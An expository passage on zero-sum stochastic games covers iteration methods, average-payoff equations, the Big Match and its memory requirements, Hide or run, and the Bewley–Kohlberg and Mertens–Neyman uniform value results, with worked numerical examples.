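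One can try to find an equilibrium by iteration, using a rule that selects a Nash equilibrium of each one-stage game in place of its value. In *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2000), Kearns, Mansour and Singh prove that this works for any such rule when the horizon is finite. For discounted games, they report a counterexample in which, for any fixed rule, the strategies are not even an approximate equilibrium at infinitely many rounds.

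The reason is that step 1 of the contraction proof fails for equilibrium payoffs. Suppose player 1 earns 0.001 from "up" and 0 from "down", while player 2 has no choice and earns 1 if player 1 goes up and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If we lower player 1's payoff from "up" to −0.001, player 1 goes down and player 2 gets 0. Changing one entry by 0.002 has moved an equilibrium payoff by 1, so multiplying future payoffs by γ no longer ensures that errors shrink. Kearns and colleagues show that iteration does converge for a less ambitious target, the payoff each player can secure whatever the other does.

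Discounting thus guarantees that stationary equilibria exist in general, but it guarantees that iteration converges only for zero-sum values and for payoffs that a player can secure alone. Even the existence proof relies on discounted payoffs being continuous in the players' strategies, and average payoffs can be discontinuous.

### The equation for the average payoff

As γ approaches 1, discounted totals usually grow without bound. To separate the growing part, write V(s) = J/(1 − γ) + h(s), with the same J for every state. Substituting this into V = TV and subtracting γJ/(1 − γ) from both sides gives J + h(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) h(s′)]. With γ = 1, this becomes the average-payoff optimality equation:

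J + h(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) h(s′)].

Here J is the average value and h is the bias function, which measures how much a starting state adds to the total payoff beyond J per stage. If the owner always repairs the machine that breaks with probability 0.1, the average is J = 10/11. In the broken state the equation is J + h(broken) = 0 + h(good), so starting with a good machine is worth 10/11 more in total than starting with a broken one. In Raghavan's game, J = 0 because player 2 can ensure that the game eventually closes. If we set h(closed) = 0, then h(open) = √3, which is also the limit of the n-stage values 0.75, 1.193, 1.440 and so on.

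A solution is as useful as a fixed point is with discounting. If player 1 plays optimally in the matrix games on the right-hand side, adding up n stages gives

E[r₁ + … + rₙ] ≥ nJ + h(s₁) − E[h(sₙ₊₁)].

The last term may not shrink, but it stays bounded. If the largest and smallest values of h differ by D, player 1's expected mean payoff is at least J − D/n in every game of n stages. Player 2 can likewise keep that payoff to at most J + D/n, so J is a uniform value and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

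Finding a solution is harder than with discounting. If h solves the equation, so does h + 5, because the change adds 5 to both sides. Shapley's operator with γ = 0.9 would reduce an error of 5 in every state to 4.5, then to 4.05, and so on towards 0. With γ = 1, the error remains 5 after any number of rounds. The operator still never increases the largest difference between two sets of guesses, but it need not reduce it, so it is not a contraction. Sometimes h is even less determined, as in a game consisting of two absorbing states that both pay 0, where J = 0 and any h is a solution.

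Undiscounted iteration may also oscillate. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, considers two states that pay 1 and −1, where play always moves from one to the other. The average is J = 0, and the equation requires h to be 1 higher in the first state than in the second. Starting from (0, 0), undiscounted iteration alternates between (1, −1) and (0, 0), so the difference between the states alternates between 2 and 0 and never settles at 1. With discounting, iteration converges to 1/(1 + γ) and −1/(1 + γ), because each reversal is smaller than the last.

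A solution with a single J may not exist. If one absorbing state pays 0 and another pays 1, the equation requires J = 0 in the first and J = 1 in the second. Each state then needs its own value J(s), and these values must satisfy a further equation, J(s) = val[Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) J(s′)], which requires the players to protect their long-run prospects before they consider the bias. Vrieze gives a full system of such equations, with a separate bias function for each player, and states that it has a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies. The system therefore has no solution for the Big Match, where one player has no such strategy.

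Federgruen gives the corresponding result for games with the same average value from every state: the single-J equation has a solution exactly when both players have optimal stationary strategies. When it has one, the n-stage total stays within a bounded distance of nJ. With one player this distance is always bounded, but in games where the equation has no solution it can grow like a fractional power of n, such as √n, and no bias function can account for that growth.

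### Removing the oscillation

Federgruen removes periodicity from a game by sometimes keeping the state where it is. For a fixed number τ between 0 and 1, the state stays the same after each stage with probability 1 − τ and otherwise follows the original transition probabilities. The stage payoffs don't change. This slows play equally in every state, so each pair of stationary strategies keeps its average payoff. In the optimality equation, only h changes, becoming h/τ.

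In Vrieze's two-state example, setting τ = 1/2 makes play equally likely to stay in the current state or switch to the other. Iteration from (0, 0) then reaches (1, −1) after one round and remains there. The difference between these two components is 2, which is the original difference of 1 divided by τ.

Lingering does not remove the arbitrary constant, but we can ignore it by measuring only the span of a set of numbers, which is the gap between the largest and the smallest. Suppose that under each pair of non-randomised stationary strategies, play eventually settles in the same group of states wherever it starts, and keeps visiting all of them. Federgruen proves that in the modified game with N states, every N rounds multiply the span of the difference between two sets of guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeated rounds therefore determine h up to a constant. J lies between the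 smallest and largest one-round increases across the states, so a user can stop when these are close enough.

This restores a contraction, but its factor depends on the transitions. If play switches between two states with probability 0.001 at each stage, one round multiplies the span by 0.998, so reducing the span from 1 to 0.001 takes 3,451 rounds. Discounting guarantees a rate set by γ in every game, but here the rate depends on how quickly the starting state stops affecting which state play is in.

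Federgruen's other method assumes only that all states have the same value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. It uses a discount rate that falls towards zero over the rounds, slowly enough that the iteration still converges. The error bound then shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, sometimes with a logarithmic factor, rather than geometrically.

### Games in which every state recurs

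The average is easiest to handle in irreducible games, where play can get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary strategies. According to Vrieze's *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (1987), Gillette introduced average-payoff games in 1957 and argued that both players have optimal stationary strategies in the irreducible case. The argument used an incorrect extension of a theorem about limits, as Liggett and Lippman pointed out in 1969. Hoffman and Karp had already used the theory of Markov decision processes to analyse irreducible games in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, and had given a convergent algorithm.

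Their algorithm alternates between the two players. Given a guess of h, it solves the matrix game in each state and fixes player 2's optimal strategy there. Player 1 then faces a one-player problem, whose solution gives the next J and h. Each round requires more computation than a round of Shapley's method because it solves for all the states together. Raghavan reports that Breton tested discounted versions of both methods on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state. Hoffman and Karp's method was better at approximating the value, and Shapley's was better at finding near-optimal strategies.

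Frequent returns to one state can replace a discount factor. Choose a state s₀ and set h(s₀) = 0. In the optimality equation, reaching s₀ then has the same effect as ending the game, and each stage before that pays r − J. The correct J makes this stopping game worth 0 from s₀. Akian and Gaubert (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Perfect Information Stochastic Mean Payoff Games*, use a reduction to discounted games for the case where the players move in turn. If the mean time to return to s₀ is at most K under all stationary strategies, K corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), so a bound of 100 stages corresponds to γ = 0.99. They prove that, for any fixed K, policy iteration, which improves strategies step by step, takes a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, regardless of the size of the payoffs.

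Strategies that are optimal for the average payoff can also be obtained as limits of discounted-optimal ones. In an irreducible game, stationary strategies that are optimal for γ have a convergent subsequence as γ approaches 1. Vrieze proves that the rescaled discounted payoffs converge to the average payoffs along this subsequence, so the limiting strategies are optimal for the average payoff. When payoffs are general, the same argument shows that limits of discounted stationary equilibria are average-payoff equilibria.

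Without irreducibility, the limit can fail because the long-run average payoff can jump, as it does in the repair example. The repair probability that keeps the rescaled discounted payoff at 1/2 tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, but an owner who never repairs has a long-run average payoff of 0.

Near-optimal stationary strategies still exist if the average value J is the same from every state. For any pair of stationary strategies, the average payoff is the average of the rescaled discounted payoffs from each state, weighted by how often play visits that state in the long run. If player 1 uses a stationary strategy that is optimal for a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the discounted payoff is at least J − ε from every state, so the average payoff is too. If the states have different values, this argument guarantees only an average of the values of the states where play ends up, and the opponent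 may be able to steer play into the worst of them, as happens in the Big Match.

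## The Big Match: a game in which near-optimal play needs memory

In 1957 Gillette described a zero-sum stochastic game with one open state and two actions for each player. Game theorists now call it the Big Match, and for Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, it is a classic example of the limits of strategies without memory. Player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 receives:

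| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 at this and every later stage | 0 at this and every later stage |
| Bottom | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

Hansen and colleagues describe the Big Match as a guessing game in which player 1 scores a point for each correct prediction of player 2's choice. Playing Bottom predicts right, and the result counts for that stage only. Playing Top predicts left, and the result becomes player 1's payoff for ever. Player 1 can play Top only once and has to decide when.

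Player 2 can toss a fair coin at every stage. Top then leads to 1 for ever or 0 for ever with equal probability, and bottom pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so player 1's expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage, whatever player 1 does. This stationary strategy holds player 1 to 1/2 under every payoff model, but it is much harder for player 1 to secure 1/2.

### The value with a discount or a deadline

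With discounting, Shapley's equation gives the answer. Multiply all totals by the discount rate λ and guess that the open state is worth 1/2. Top then gives 1 against left and 0 against right. Bottom gives (1 − λ)/2 against left and λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2 against right. If player 1 plays top with probability p, the expected payoff is

- p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)/2 against left;
- (1 − p)(1 + λ)/2 against right.

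The two are equal, at 1/2, when p = λ/(1 + λ). Player 2's coin toss holds player 1 to at most 1/2, so the value is 1/2 for every λ, as guessed. At λ = 0.01, player 1 plays top with probability 1/101 at every stage.

The calculation for a deadline is similar. Suppose m stages remain, counting the current one, and an open game with m − 1 stages left is worth (m − 1)/2 in total. Top then gives a total of m against left and 0 against right, while bottom gives (m − 1)/2 and (m + 1)/2. If player 1 plays top with probability 1/(m + 1), the expected total is the same against either column, which guarantees m/2, or 1/2 per stage. This probability is 1/2 at the last stage, 1/3 at the one before, and 1/101 when 100 stages remain.

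In a game of n stages, this strategy is equivalent to deciding at random, before play begins, when to play top for the first time, with all n stages and "never" equally likely. If player 2 plays right at stage t, player 1 receives 1 at that stage if player 1 has not played top by the end of it, which has probability (n − t + 1)/(n + 1). If player 2 plays left at stage t, that choice adds to player 1's total only if player 1 first plays top at that stage. This has probability 1/(n + 1), and player 1 then receives 1 at each of the n − t + 1 stages from t onwards. The two expected contributions are equal, so every sequence of choices by player 2 gives player 1 an expected total of exactly n/2.

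The average payoff has no last stage, and no probability distribution makes infinitely many stopping stages equally likely.

### Stationary strategies guarantee nothing

As λ falls to 0, the optimal probability λ/(1 + λ) also falls to 0, so the limiting strategy never plays top. Player 2 can respond by always playing left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 at every stage. The limiting strategy therefore secures only 0, even though the optimal strategy for each positive λ secures 1/2.

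Player 1 also guarantees only 0 by playing top with the same positive probability at every stage. If player 2 always plays right, then with probability 1 player 1 eventually plays top and receives 0 from then on, so the long-run average is 0. Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees only 0. The strategy that is optimal for λ = 0.01, in which player 1 plays top with probability 1/101 at each stage, gives the following mean payoffs per stage.

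| Length of game | Player 2 always plays right | Player 2 always plays left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 stages | 0.947 | 0.053 |
| 100 stages | 0.630 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 stages | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 stages | 0.010 | 0.990 |

With λ = 0.01, the discounted payoff is exactly 1/2 in both columns. The strategy suits games that last about a hundred stages. It stops too late against left in much shorter games and too early against right in much longer ones.

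### Why it does not help to know the stage number

A Markov strategy can lower the probability of top as the game goes on. Let pₜ be the probability of top at stage t if play is still open. Player 2's reply depends on whether the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite or finite.

1. If the sum is infinite, player 2 always plays right. The probability that play is still open after n stages is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ) and so goes to 0. Player 1 ends up with 0 for ever.
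2. If the sum is finite, choose any small δ > 0. There is a stage T after which the remaining probabilities add up to less than δ. Player 2 plays right up to stage T and left afterwards. If player 1 plays top by stage T, the payoff is 0 for ever. If not, player 1 receives 0 at every later stage unless top comes up after T, which has probability below δ. The expected mean payoff over n stages is at most T/n + δ, which approaches δ as n grows.

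For example, suppose pₜ = 1/(t + 1), so that the sum of the pₜ is infinite. Against a player 2 who always plays right, play is still open after n stages with probability 1/(n + 1), and player 1's mean payoff over 1,000 stages is about 0.006. Now suppose pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², so that the sum is finite. The terms from stage 100 onwards add up to less than 0.01, so player 2 can keep the long-run average below 0.01 by playing right for 99 stages and then left for ever.

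Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, call every strategy that depends only on the stage number worthless for player 1. They warn that it would be wrong to conclude from the sunk-cost principle that every strategy is worthless. By that principle, a decision should depend only on what can still happen. As long as play is open, the game ahead is always the same Big Match, so remembering the past would seem useless.

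Neyman explains why memory can help even though the players have optimal Markov strategies for any one weighting of the stages, such as a known deadline or discount rate. History becomes useful when a single strategy has to do well under many weightings. If past play has been favourable under some of them, the player can adjust later play to protect the result under the others. In the Big Match, a player 1 who has already collected many 1s has done well enough for a short game and can play for a long one.

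### Opponents who cannot change course

Player 2 defeats Markov strategies of the second kind by switching from right to left. In *Playing against a stationary opponent*, Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) ask how much simpler player 1's task becomes if player 2 must use a stationary strategy. They are motivated by planning under uncertainty, where nature may choose unfavourable transition probabilities but cannot change them later.

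In the Big Match, player 1 can easily get an expected payoff of 1/2 per stage if player 2 plays left with the same probability y at every stage. Player 1 plays top with probability 1/2 at the first stage and bottom at every later one. Top leads to an expected payoff of y per stage and bottom to 1 − y, and these average 1/2 for every y. But if player 2 could change course, they would play right once and then left, and player 1 would get nothing after the first stage.

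Adding one action for player 2 makes Markov strategies fail even here. Suppose player 2 can also pass, which gives player 1 exactly 1/2 and lets play continue, even if player 1 has chosen top. The value is still 1/2. If player 2 usually passes, playing top once will probably have no lasting effect, so player 1 needs to be ready to repeat it. Player 1 can do this by tossing a fair coin before each stage, playing top as long as it lands heads, and playing bottom forever from the first tails. This strategy gives a long-run average of exactly 1/2 against every stationary opponent.

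Player 1 only has to remember whether the coin has ever landed tails. Yet Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that no Markov strategy comes close to securing 1/2 in this game. Player 1 must play top zero times with probability about 1/2, once with probability about 1/4, twice with probability about 1/8, and so on. A Markov strategy makes a fresh random choice at each stage, and independent choices cannot approximate that distribution.

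### Blackwell and Ferguson's count

Blackwell and Ferguson solved the original game in 1968, with a strategy that responds to how player 2 has played. In Renault's presentation, player 1 first picks a positive integer M, where a larger M means more caution. Let Rₜ and Lₜ be the numbers of times player 2 has played right and left before stage t. The count is

kₜ = M + Rₜ − Lₜ.

The count kₜ starts at M, goes up by 1 whenever player 2 plays right, and goes down by 1 whenever player 2 plays left. If play is still open at stage t, player 1 plays top with probability 1/(kₜ + 1)². This probability is 1 when the count is 0, so the count never becomes negative while play is open.

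The formula is the same as in the failed Markov strategy with pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², but with the count in place of the stage number. The replies that defeat Markov strategies no longer work. If player 2 always plays right, the count keeps rising and the probability that player 1 ever plays top is only 1/(M + 1), so player 1 averages M/(M + 1). If player 2 waits until top is unlikely and then switches to left for good, the count falls by 1 at every stage, which makes top more likely each time, and player 1 is certain to play it by the time the count reaches 0.

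Here is a short play with M = 2, in which player 2 chooses right, left, left, left, right.

| Stage | Count | Probability of top if still open | Player 2's choice | Overall probability of stopping here | Payoff after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/9 | Right | 1/9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/16 | Left | 1/18 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/9 | Left | 5/54 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | Left | 5/27 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Right | 5/9 | 0 |

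Player 2 takes a risk each time it plays left to push the count down to 0, and then plays right at the stage where player 1 is certain to choose top. The probabilities of the rows that lead to 1 add up to 1/3, so player 1 has a 1/3 chance of ending up receiving 1 forever. When M = 2, no strategy of player 2 can bring the long-run average below 1/3.

### Why the count secures almost 1/2

Renault proves that for every M, every number of stages T and every strategy of player 2, player 1's expected mean payoff over the T stages is at least

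M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

We can treat player 2's choices as a sequence fixed in advance. As long as play is open, player 1 has always played bottom, so player 1's actions have given player 2 nothing to respond to. The proof scores each position 1/2 while play is open, 1 if it has closed in player 1's favour and 0 if it has closed against player 1.

We first show that, from a count of k, the expected score after any number of further stages is at least g(k) = k/(2(k + 1)). With no further stages, the score is 1/2, which is more than g(k). Suppose the claim holds for some number of stages, and add one more at the start. Let p = 1/(k + 1)² be the probability of top.

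- If player 2 plays left, player 1 scores 1 with probability p and otherwise continues from k − 1. The expected score is at least p + (1 − p)g(k − 1), which simplifies to g(k).
- If player 2 plays right, player 1 scores 0 with probability p and otherwise continues from k + 1. The expected score is at least (1 − p)g(k + 1), which also simplifies to g(k).

At k = 0 the bound is 0 and holds trivially. The square in the formula for p makes both cases equal g(k), so player 2 cannot lower the bound by either choice.

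The second step relates scores to payoffs. They are the same once play has closed. While play is open, the score is 1/2 per stage but the actual payoffs are 0s and 1s. Because the count is never negative, lefts have outnumbered rights by at most M. After t open stages, the total score is t/2 and player 1 has received at least (t − M)/2, a shortfall of at most M/2. The mean payoff over T stages is therefore at most M/(2T) below the mean score.

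With M = 99, the first term is 0.495. The second is at most 0.005 when the game has at least 9,900 stages, so player 1 secures at least 0.49 in every such game. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but requires a longer game. Since player 1 doesn't need to know T, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a coin, the uniform value of the Big Match is 1/2.

Player 1 cannot remove the ε. To secure exactly 1/2 in a game of n stages, player 1 must play top at the first stage with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability differs for each n, so no strategy secures exactly 1/2 for two different values of n.

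When the count is k ≥ 1, the strategy's probability 1/(k + 1)² is optimal for the discount rate λ = 1/(k(k + 2)). Player 1 therefore behaves at each stage as if future payoffs were discounted at this rate, becoming more patient after each right and less patient after each left. Mertens and Neyman's strategy for finite zero-sum games adjusts the discount rate in a similar way.

### What the guarantee leaves out

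The guarantee concerns the mean payoff from the first stage onwards, so player 1 may still go through long spells of low payoffs. Suppose M = 9 and player 2 plays right 1,000 times. The count is then 1,009, and play is still open with probability 0.90. If play is open and player 2 now plays left 500 times, the probability that player 1 plays top during those stages is below one in a thousand, so player 1 almost certainly receives 0 in all of them. The mean over all 1,500 stages is still about two thirds, because player 1 received 1 in each of the first 1,000.

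This weakness is not specific to Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, considers a player 1 who wants a good mean payoff over every block of n consecutive stages, for all large n and wherever the block begins. The value is close to 1/2 for long blocks if player 1 knows in advance which block will count, but player 1 can guarantee no more than 0 with a single strategy for all blocks.

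In Ziliotto's argument, player 2 plays left with a small fixed probability and right otherwise. Player 1 should avoid playing top against this opponent, because it would almost certainly lead to 0 for ever. But sooner or later, player 2 will by chance play left for a whole block, and player 1 cannot tell whether this is a coincidence or player 2 has switched to left for good. Not playing top gives 0 over the block in either case, while playing top almost certainly leads to 0 for ever if the run was a coincidence, so no strategy can do well in both cases.

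### How much player 1 must remember

After n stages, Blackwell and Ferguson's count can have any of roughly n values. Researchers have since asked how much of this information player 1 needs. They measure it by the number of memory states, which are the possible summaries of past play that the player can carry from one stage to the next. The player updates the memory state after each stage, possibly at random, and chooses actions based on the current memory state, the state of the game and, in some strategies, the stage number. A Markov strategy has a single memory state.

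What player 1 can guarantee in the Big Match depends on whether player 1's memory is public, meaning that the opponent can observe it before acting, or private. The table gives the guarantees for each kind of memory.

| Memory | Uses the stage number? | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states, public or private | No | 0 |
| Finitely many public states | Yes | 0 |
| Two private states | Yes | 1/2 − ε |
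| On the order of log n public states by stage n | No | 1/2 − ε |
| Exact count, on the order of n public states by stage n | No | 1/2 − ε |

Hansen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small public memory is enough for near-optimal play in every finite zero-sum stochastic game. For any ε > 0, each player has a strategy that is ε-optimal in all sufficiently long games and, with probability close to 1, uses at most a constant times log n memory states in the first n stages. The constant is proportional to 1/ε.

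The new strategy saves memory by counting approximately. Mertens and Neyman's strategy keeps a running total, which changes after each stage by roughly the difference between the payoff received and the value. In the new strategy, each value the counter can take is a fixed factor c, slightly above 1, times the previous one, and the counter moves between neighbouring values at random. To register an increase of d, it moves from s up to cs with probability d/(s(c − 1)), so the expected increase is exactly d. With c = 1.02 and s = 1,000, for instance, an increase of 0.5 moves the counter to 1,020 with probability 1/40 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To grow by a factor of a million, the counter then passes through about 700 values instead of about a million. At each stage, the player uses an optimal strategy for a discount rate that falls as the counter rises.

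The random updating is essential. If a player updates memory by a deterministic rule, an opponent who knows the rule can work out the memory state from past play, so the memory is public. Hansen and colleagues show that in the Big Match, any strategy that updates deterministically and does not use the stage number needs at least on the order of n memory states to secure a positive payoff in a game of length n, even if it does so only for infinitely many n. Among such strategies, Blackwell and Ferguson's count therefore uses as few memory states as possible, up to a constant factor.

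### Public and private memory

With a fixed number K of public memory states, player 1 can guarantee nothing above 0 in the Big Match, even when using the stage number and updating at random. The proof by Hansen and colleagues extends the argument against Markov strategies:

1. Player 2 starts with the plan of always playing right. If this still pays player 1 more than a small amount δ at some late stages, play must often be open there. At each of these stages, at least one memory state occurs with a probability that is not negligible.
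2. In those memory states, player 1 must hardly ever play top at late stages, since otherwise play would already have closed at 0. Player 2 can therefore change the plan to left in those states, from some late stage onwards, with very little risk.
3. If the new plan still pays player 1 more than δ at some late stages, player 2 switches another memory state to left at each of them. Repeating this gives a list of plans.
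4. At any late stage there are only K memory states to switch, so at most K + 1 plans on the list can pay player 1 more than δ there. Player 2 draws one plan at random from a list of more than (K + 1)/δ plans, which keeps player 1's expected payoff below 2δ at every late stage.

When K = 1, the plans are "always right" and "right, then left from some stage on", the two replies that defeat Markov strategies. The proof relies on player 2 seeing the memory state, because the actions in the plans depend on that state.

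The result changes if player 1's memory is hidden from player 2. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* answers a long-standing question by constructing a near-optimal strategy with two private memory states, called alert and safe here. The strategy divides the game into blocks of slowly increasing length and starts each block in the alert state. While alert, player 1 plays top with a probability that rises during the block. Each time player 2 plays right, player 1 moves to the safe state with a small fixed probability. Once in the safe state, player 1 plays bottom for the rest of the block.

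Player 1 keeps no count of rights and lefts, but player 2 faces much the same risks as if player 1 did. Within a block, the probability that player 1 stops at a given stage is proportional to e raised to the power −δ(R − L), where R and L are the numbers of rights and lefts so far in the block and δ is a small constant, so each right divides this probability by a fixed factor and each left multiplies it by the same factor. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy stores R − L, whereas here the difference affects only how likely player 1 is to be still alert.

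This works only if player 2 cannot see the memory state. Otherwise, player 2 could play left at no risk until the end of the block when player 1 was safe, and play right when player 1 was alert. Hansen and colleagues point out that this matters for strategies that run on computers for a long time, because every backup copy of a private memory is another place where an opponent might read it. Reading the memory gives the opponent no advantage if the strategy was designed for public memory, so operators can keep several copies and use them to detect and correct tampering.

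Player 1 also needs to know the stage number here, because without it no finite memory is enough, even if that memory is private. In 2025, Hansen and colleagues left open whether every finite zero-sum stochastic game has near-optimal strategies with finite private memory. They had already proved this for absorbing games, which, like the Big Match, have only one state that play can leave. They also left open whether log n is the smallest possible number of public states.

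## Hide or run, and the theorem for all finite zero-sum games

In the Big Match, the discounted value is 1/2 at every discount rate, and the hard part is finding player 1's strategy. Hide or run is also a zero-sum game with one open state, but a simple strategy does well in it, and its value changes with the discount rate λ. The way the value changes suggests how to prove that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value.

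Player 1 is hiding and wants to run home. Player 2 has a single snowball. At each stage player 1 hides or runs, player 2 waits or throws, and player 1 receives:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0, and play continues | 1 at this and every later stage |
| Run | 1 at this and every later stage | 0 at this and every later stage |

Player 1 gets home by running when player 2 waits, or by hiding when player 2 throws the snowball. Player 1 loses only by running when player 2 throws.

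### The discounted value

Let v be the discounted value of the open state, multiplied by λ. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, player 1 gets 0 now and the rest of the game is worth (1 − λ)v. If player 1 runs with probability p, the expected payoff is

- p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)v against waiting;
- 1 − p against throwing.

At the optimum both equal v. The second gives p = 1 − v, and substituting this into the first gives (1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

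v = 1/(1 + √λ), with p = √λ/(1 + √λ).

The value is 0.909 at λ = 0.01 and 0.990 at λ = 0.0001. Player 2's optimal probability of throwing is also p.

The square root comes from balancing two risks. Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability p at every stage. If player 2 throws immediately, player 1's expected payoff falls by p. If player 2 always waits, player 1 hides for about 1/p stages, each with a weight of about λ, so the delay lowers the expected payoff by about λ/p. The larger of the two losses is smallest when p = λ/p, which means p = √λ. With λ = 0.0001 and both players playing optimally, the game stays undecided for about 50 stages on average. Player 1 then loses about 0.005 through the delay and another 0.005 through the chance of running into a throw.

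### The average payoff

As in the Big Match, the limit of player 1's optimal strategy as λ falls to 0 is worthless, because under it player 1 never runs and player 2 can wait for ever.

Suppose instead that player 1 runs with a fixed probability ε at every stage. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually gets home with probability 1. If player 2 throws at some stage, the game ends there, and player 1 is running at that stage with probability only ε. The long-run average is therefore at least 1 − ε against every strategy. Player 1 spends at most 1/ε stages hiding on average, so the expected mean payoff over n stages is at least 1 − ε − 1/(εn). With ε = 0.01, this is at least 0.989 in every game of 100,000 stages or more. The uniform value is therefore 1.

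No strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of exactly 1. If player 1 never runs while player 2 waits, player 2 can wait forever and the payoff is 0. Otherwise there is a first stage at which player 1 runs with positive probability q. Player 2 can wait until that stage and then throw, which gives player 1 an expected average of 1 − q.

In Hide or run, player 1 needs no memory, unlike in the Big Match. The game is recursive, which means that payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state. Li and Sorin (2018), in *Uniform Value for Recursive Games with Compact Actions*, prove that both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies in every recursive game with finitely many states. In the Big Match, player 1 earns 0s and 1s while play is open and has to balance them against the risk of stopping. A recursive game doesn't require this balancing, so player 1 can aim at a fixed target slightly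 below the value. If player 1 treats an open game as worth 0.9, the resulting matrix game has value 1/(2 − 0.9) = 0.909, which is above the target, and player 1 secures this value by running with probability 1/11. Li and Sorin point out that players who use such strategies don't need to see each other's actions.

### Values as series in fractional powers

For small λ, the value of hide or run expands as

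1/(1 + √λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − λ√λ + …

With one player, the discounted value near λ = 0 is a ratio of polynomials, so its expansion contains only whole powers of λ. With two players, the randomising can bring in roots. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it never brings in anything worse. In every finite zero-sum stochastic game there is a whole number M such that, for all small enough λ and every state s,

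v_λ(s) = r₀(s) + r₁(s)λ^(1/M) + r₂(s)λ^(2/M) + …

In hide or run, M = 2. Renault presents the proof, which has three steps:

1. List the conditions for a number w to be the value and for p and q to be optimal strategies. In hide or run, player 1 secures w if p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)w ≥ w and 1 − p ≥ w, and player 2 holds player 1 to w if q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)w ≤ w and 1 − q ≤ w. Every finite game has such a list, made up of finitely many polynomial inequalities.
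2. Eliminate the strategies. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, what remains is again a finite list of polynomial conditions, now on λ and w alone. In hide or run it is the quadratic equation above, with w between 0 and 1.
3. A bounded function that satisfies such a list has an expansion in fractional powers near 0.

Therefore v_λ converges to r₀ as λ falls to 0. It cannot oscillate forever, and its total movement up and down is finite. In hide or run, the slope of v_λ is about −1/(2√λ), which steepens without bound near 0, but the total change between λ and 0 is only about √λ.

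Convergence may still be slow. Ziliotto quotes Oliu-Barton's lower bound on the first fractional power that appears. The bound is k to the power −√k, where k is the number of states times the number of player 1's actions. Hide or run has three states and two actions, so the bound is 0.012, although the true power is 1/2. If a game converged as slowly as λ to the power 0.012, that term would still be 0.84 at λ = 0.000001.

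### The same limit for finite games

Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the values of the n-stage games, measured per stage, converge to the same limit, called the limit value. With n stages left, the current stage accounts for 1/n of the remaining total, just as it does with a discount rate of 1/n. In hide or run, the two values are close even for fairly short games.

| Stages n | Value per stage of the n-stage game | Discounted value at λ = 1/n |
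|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 100 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Renault gives a proof that he attributes to Neyman. Going from n stages to n + 1 adds an error no larger than the difference between the discounted values at rates 1/n and 1/(n + 1), and averaging shrinks the errors from shorter games. Since the total change in the discounted values is finite, the error tends to 0. The finite-horizon values themselves need not have a series in fractional powers. Bewley and Kohlberg found a game in which they behave like (ln n)/n.

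The match between horizons and discount rates also yields strategies. Ragel and Ziliotto (2024) prove in *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* that a player plays nearly optimally in every long game of known length by using, with m stages left, an optimal strategy for the discount rate 1/m. With 100 stages left in hide or run, this player runs with probability 0.091, compared with the exact optimum of 0.093.

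Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto (2018), in *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games*, prove that when λ is small and both players use optimal strategies, the expected payoff accumulated over the first tenth of the game, measured by discounted weight, is about a tenth of the limit value, and likewise for any other fraction. Optimal play by patient players therefore does not trade low payoffs early for better states later. Hide or run does begin with a run of zeros, but at λ = 0.0001 those 50 or so stages carry about half a percent of the total weight.

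### What the uniform value adds

A game can have a limit value even if no single strategy works well in all long games. Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral (2018), in *Definable Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, note that in some games the values converge but there is no uniform value.

The Big Match becomes such a game if player 1 can see neither player 2's actions nor the payoffs. The limit value is still 1/2, because player 1's optimal strategies for a known deadline or discount rate use no observations. But without observations, player 1's strategies can depend only on the stage number. Such strategies guarantee nothing when the length of the game is unknown, so there is no uniform value.

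Bewley and Kohlberg's result therefore left open whether players who see everything always have a single strategy that works well in all sufficiently long games. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that they do in every finite zero-sum stochastic game.

### Mertens and Neyman's strategy

In Renault's version of the proof, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Player 1 keeps a running score and a discount rate, and proceeds as follows:

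1. Choose a small starting rate λ₁, at which the discounted value is within ε of the limit value, and the starting score that corresponds to it.
2. At stage t, play an optimal strategy for the current discount rate λₜ in the current state.
3. Add to the score the payoff just received, minus the discounted value of the new state at rate λₜ, plus 4ε. If this takes the score below its starting level, reset it to that level.
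4. Read off the next discount rate from the score. The higher the score, the lower the rate.

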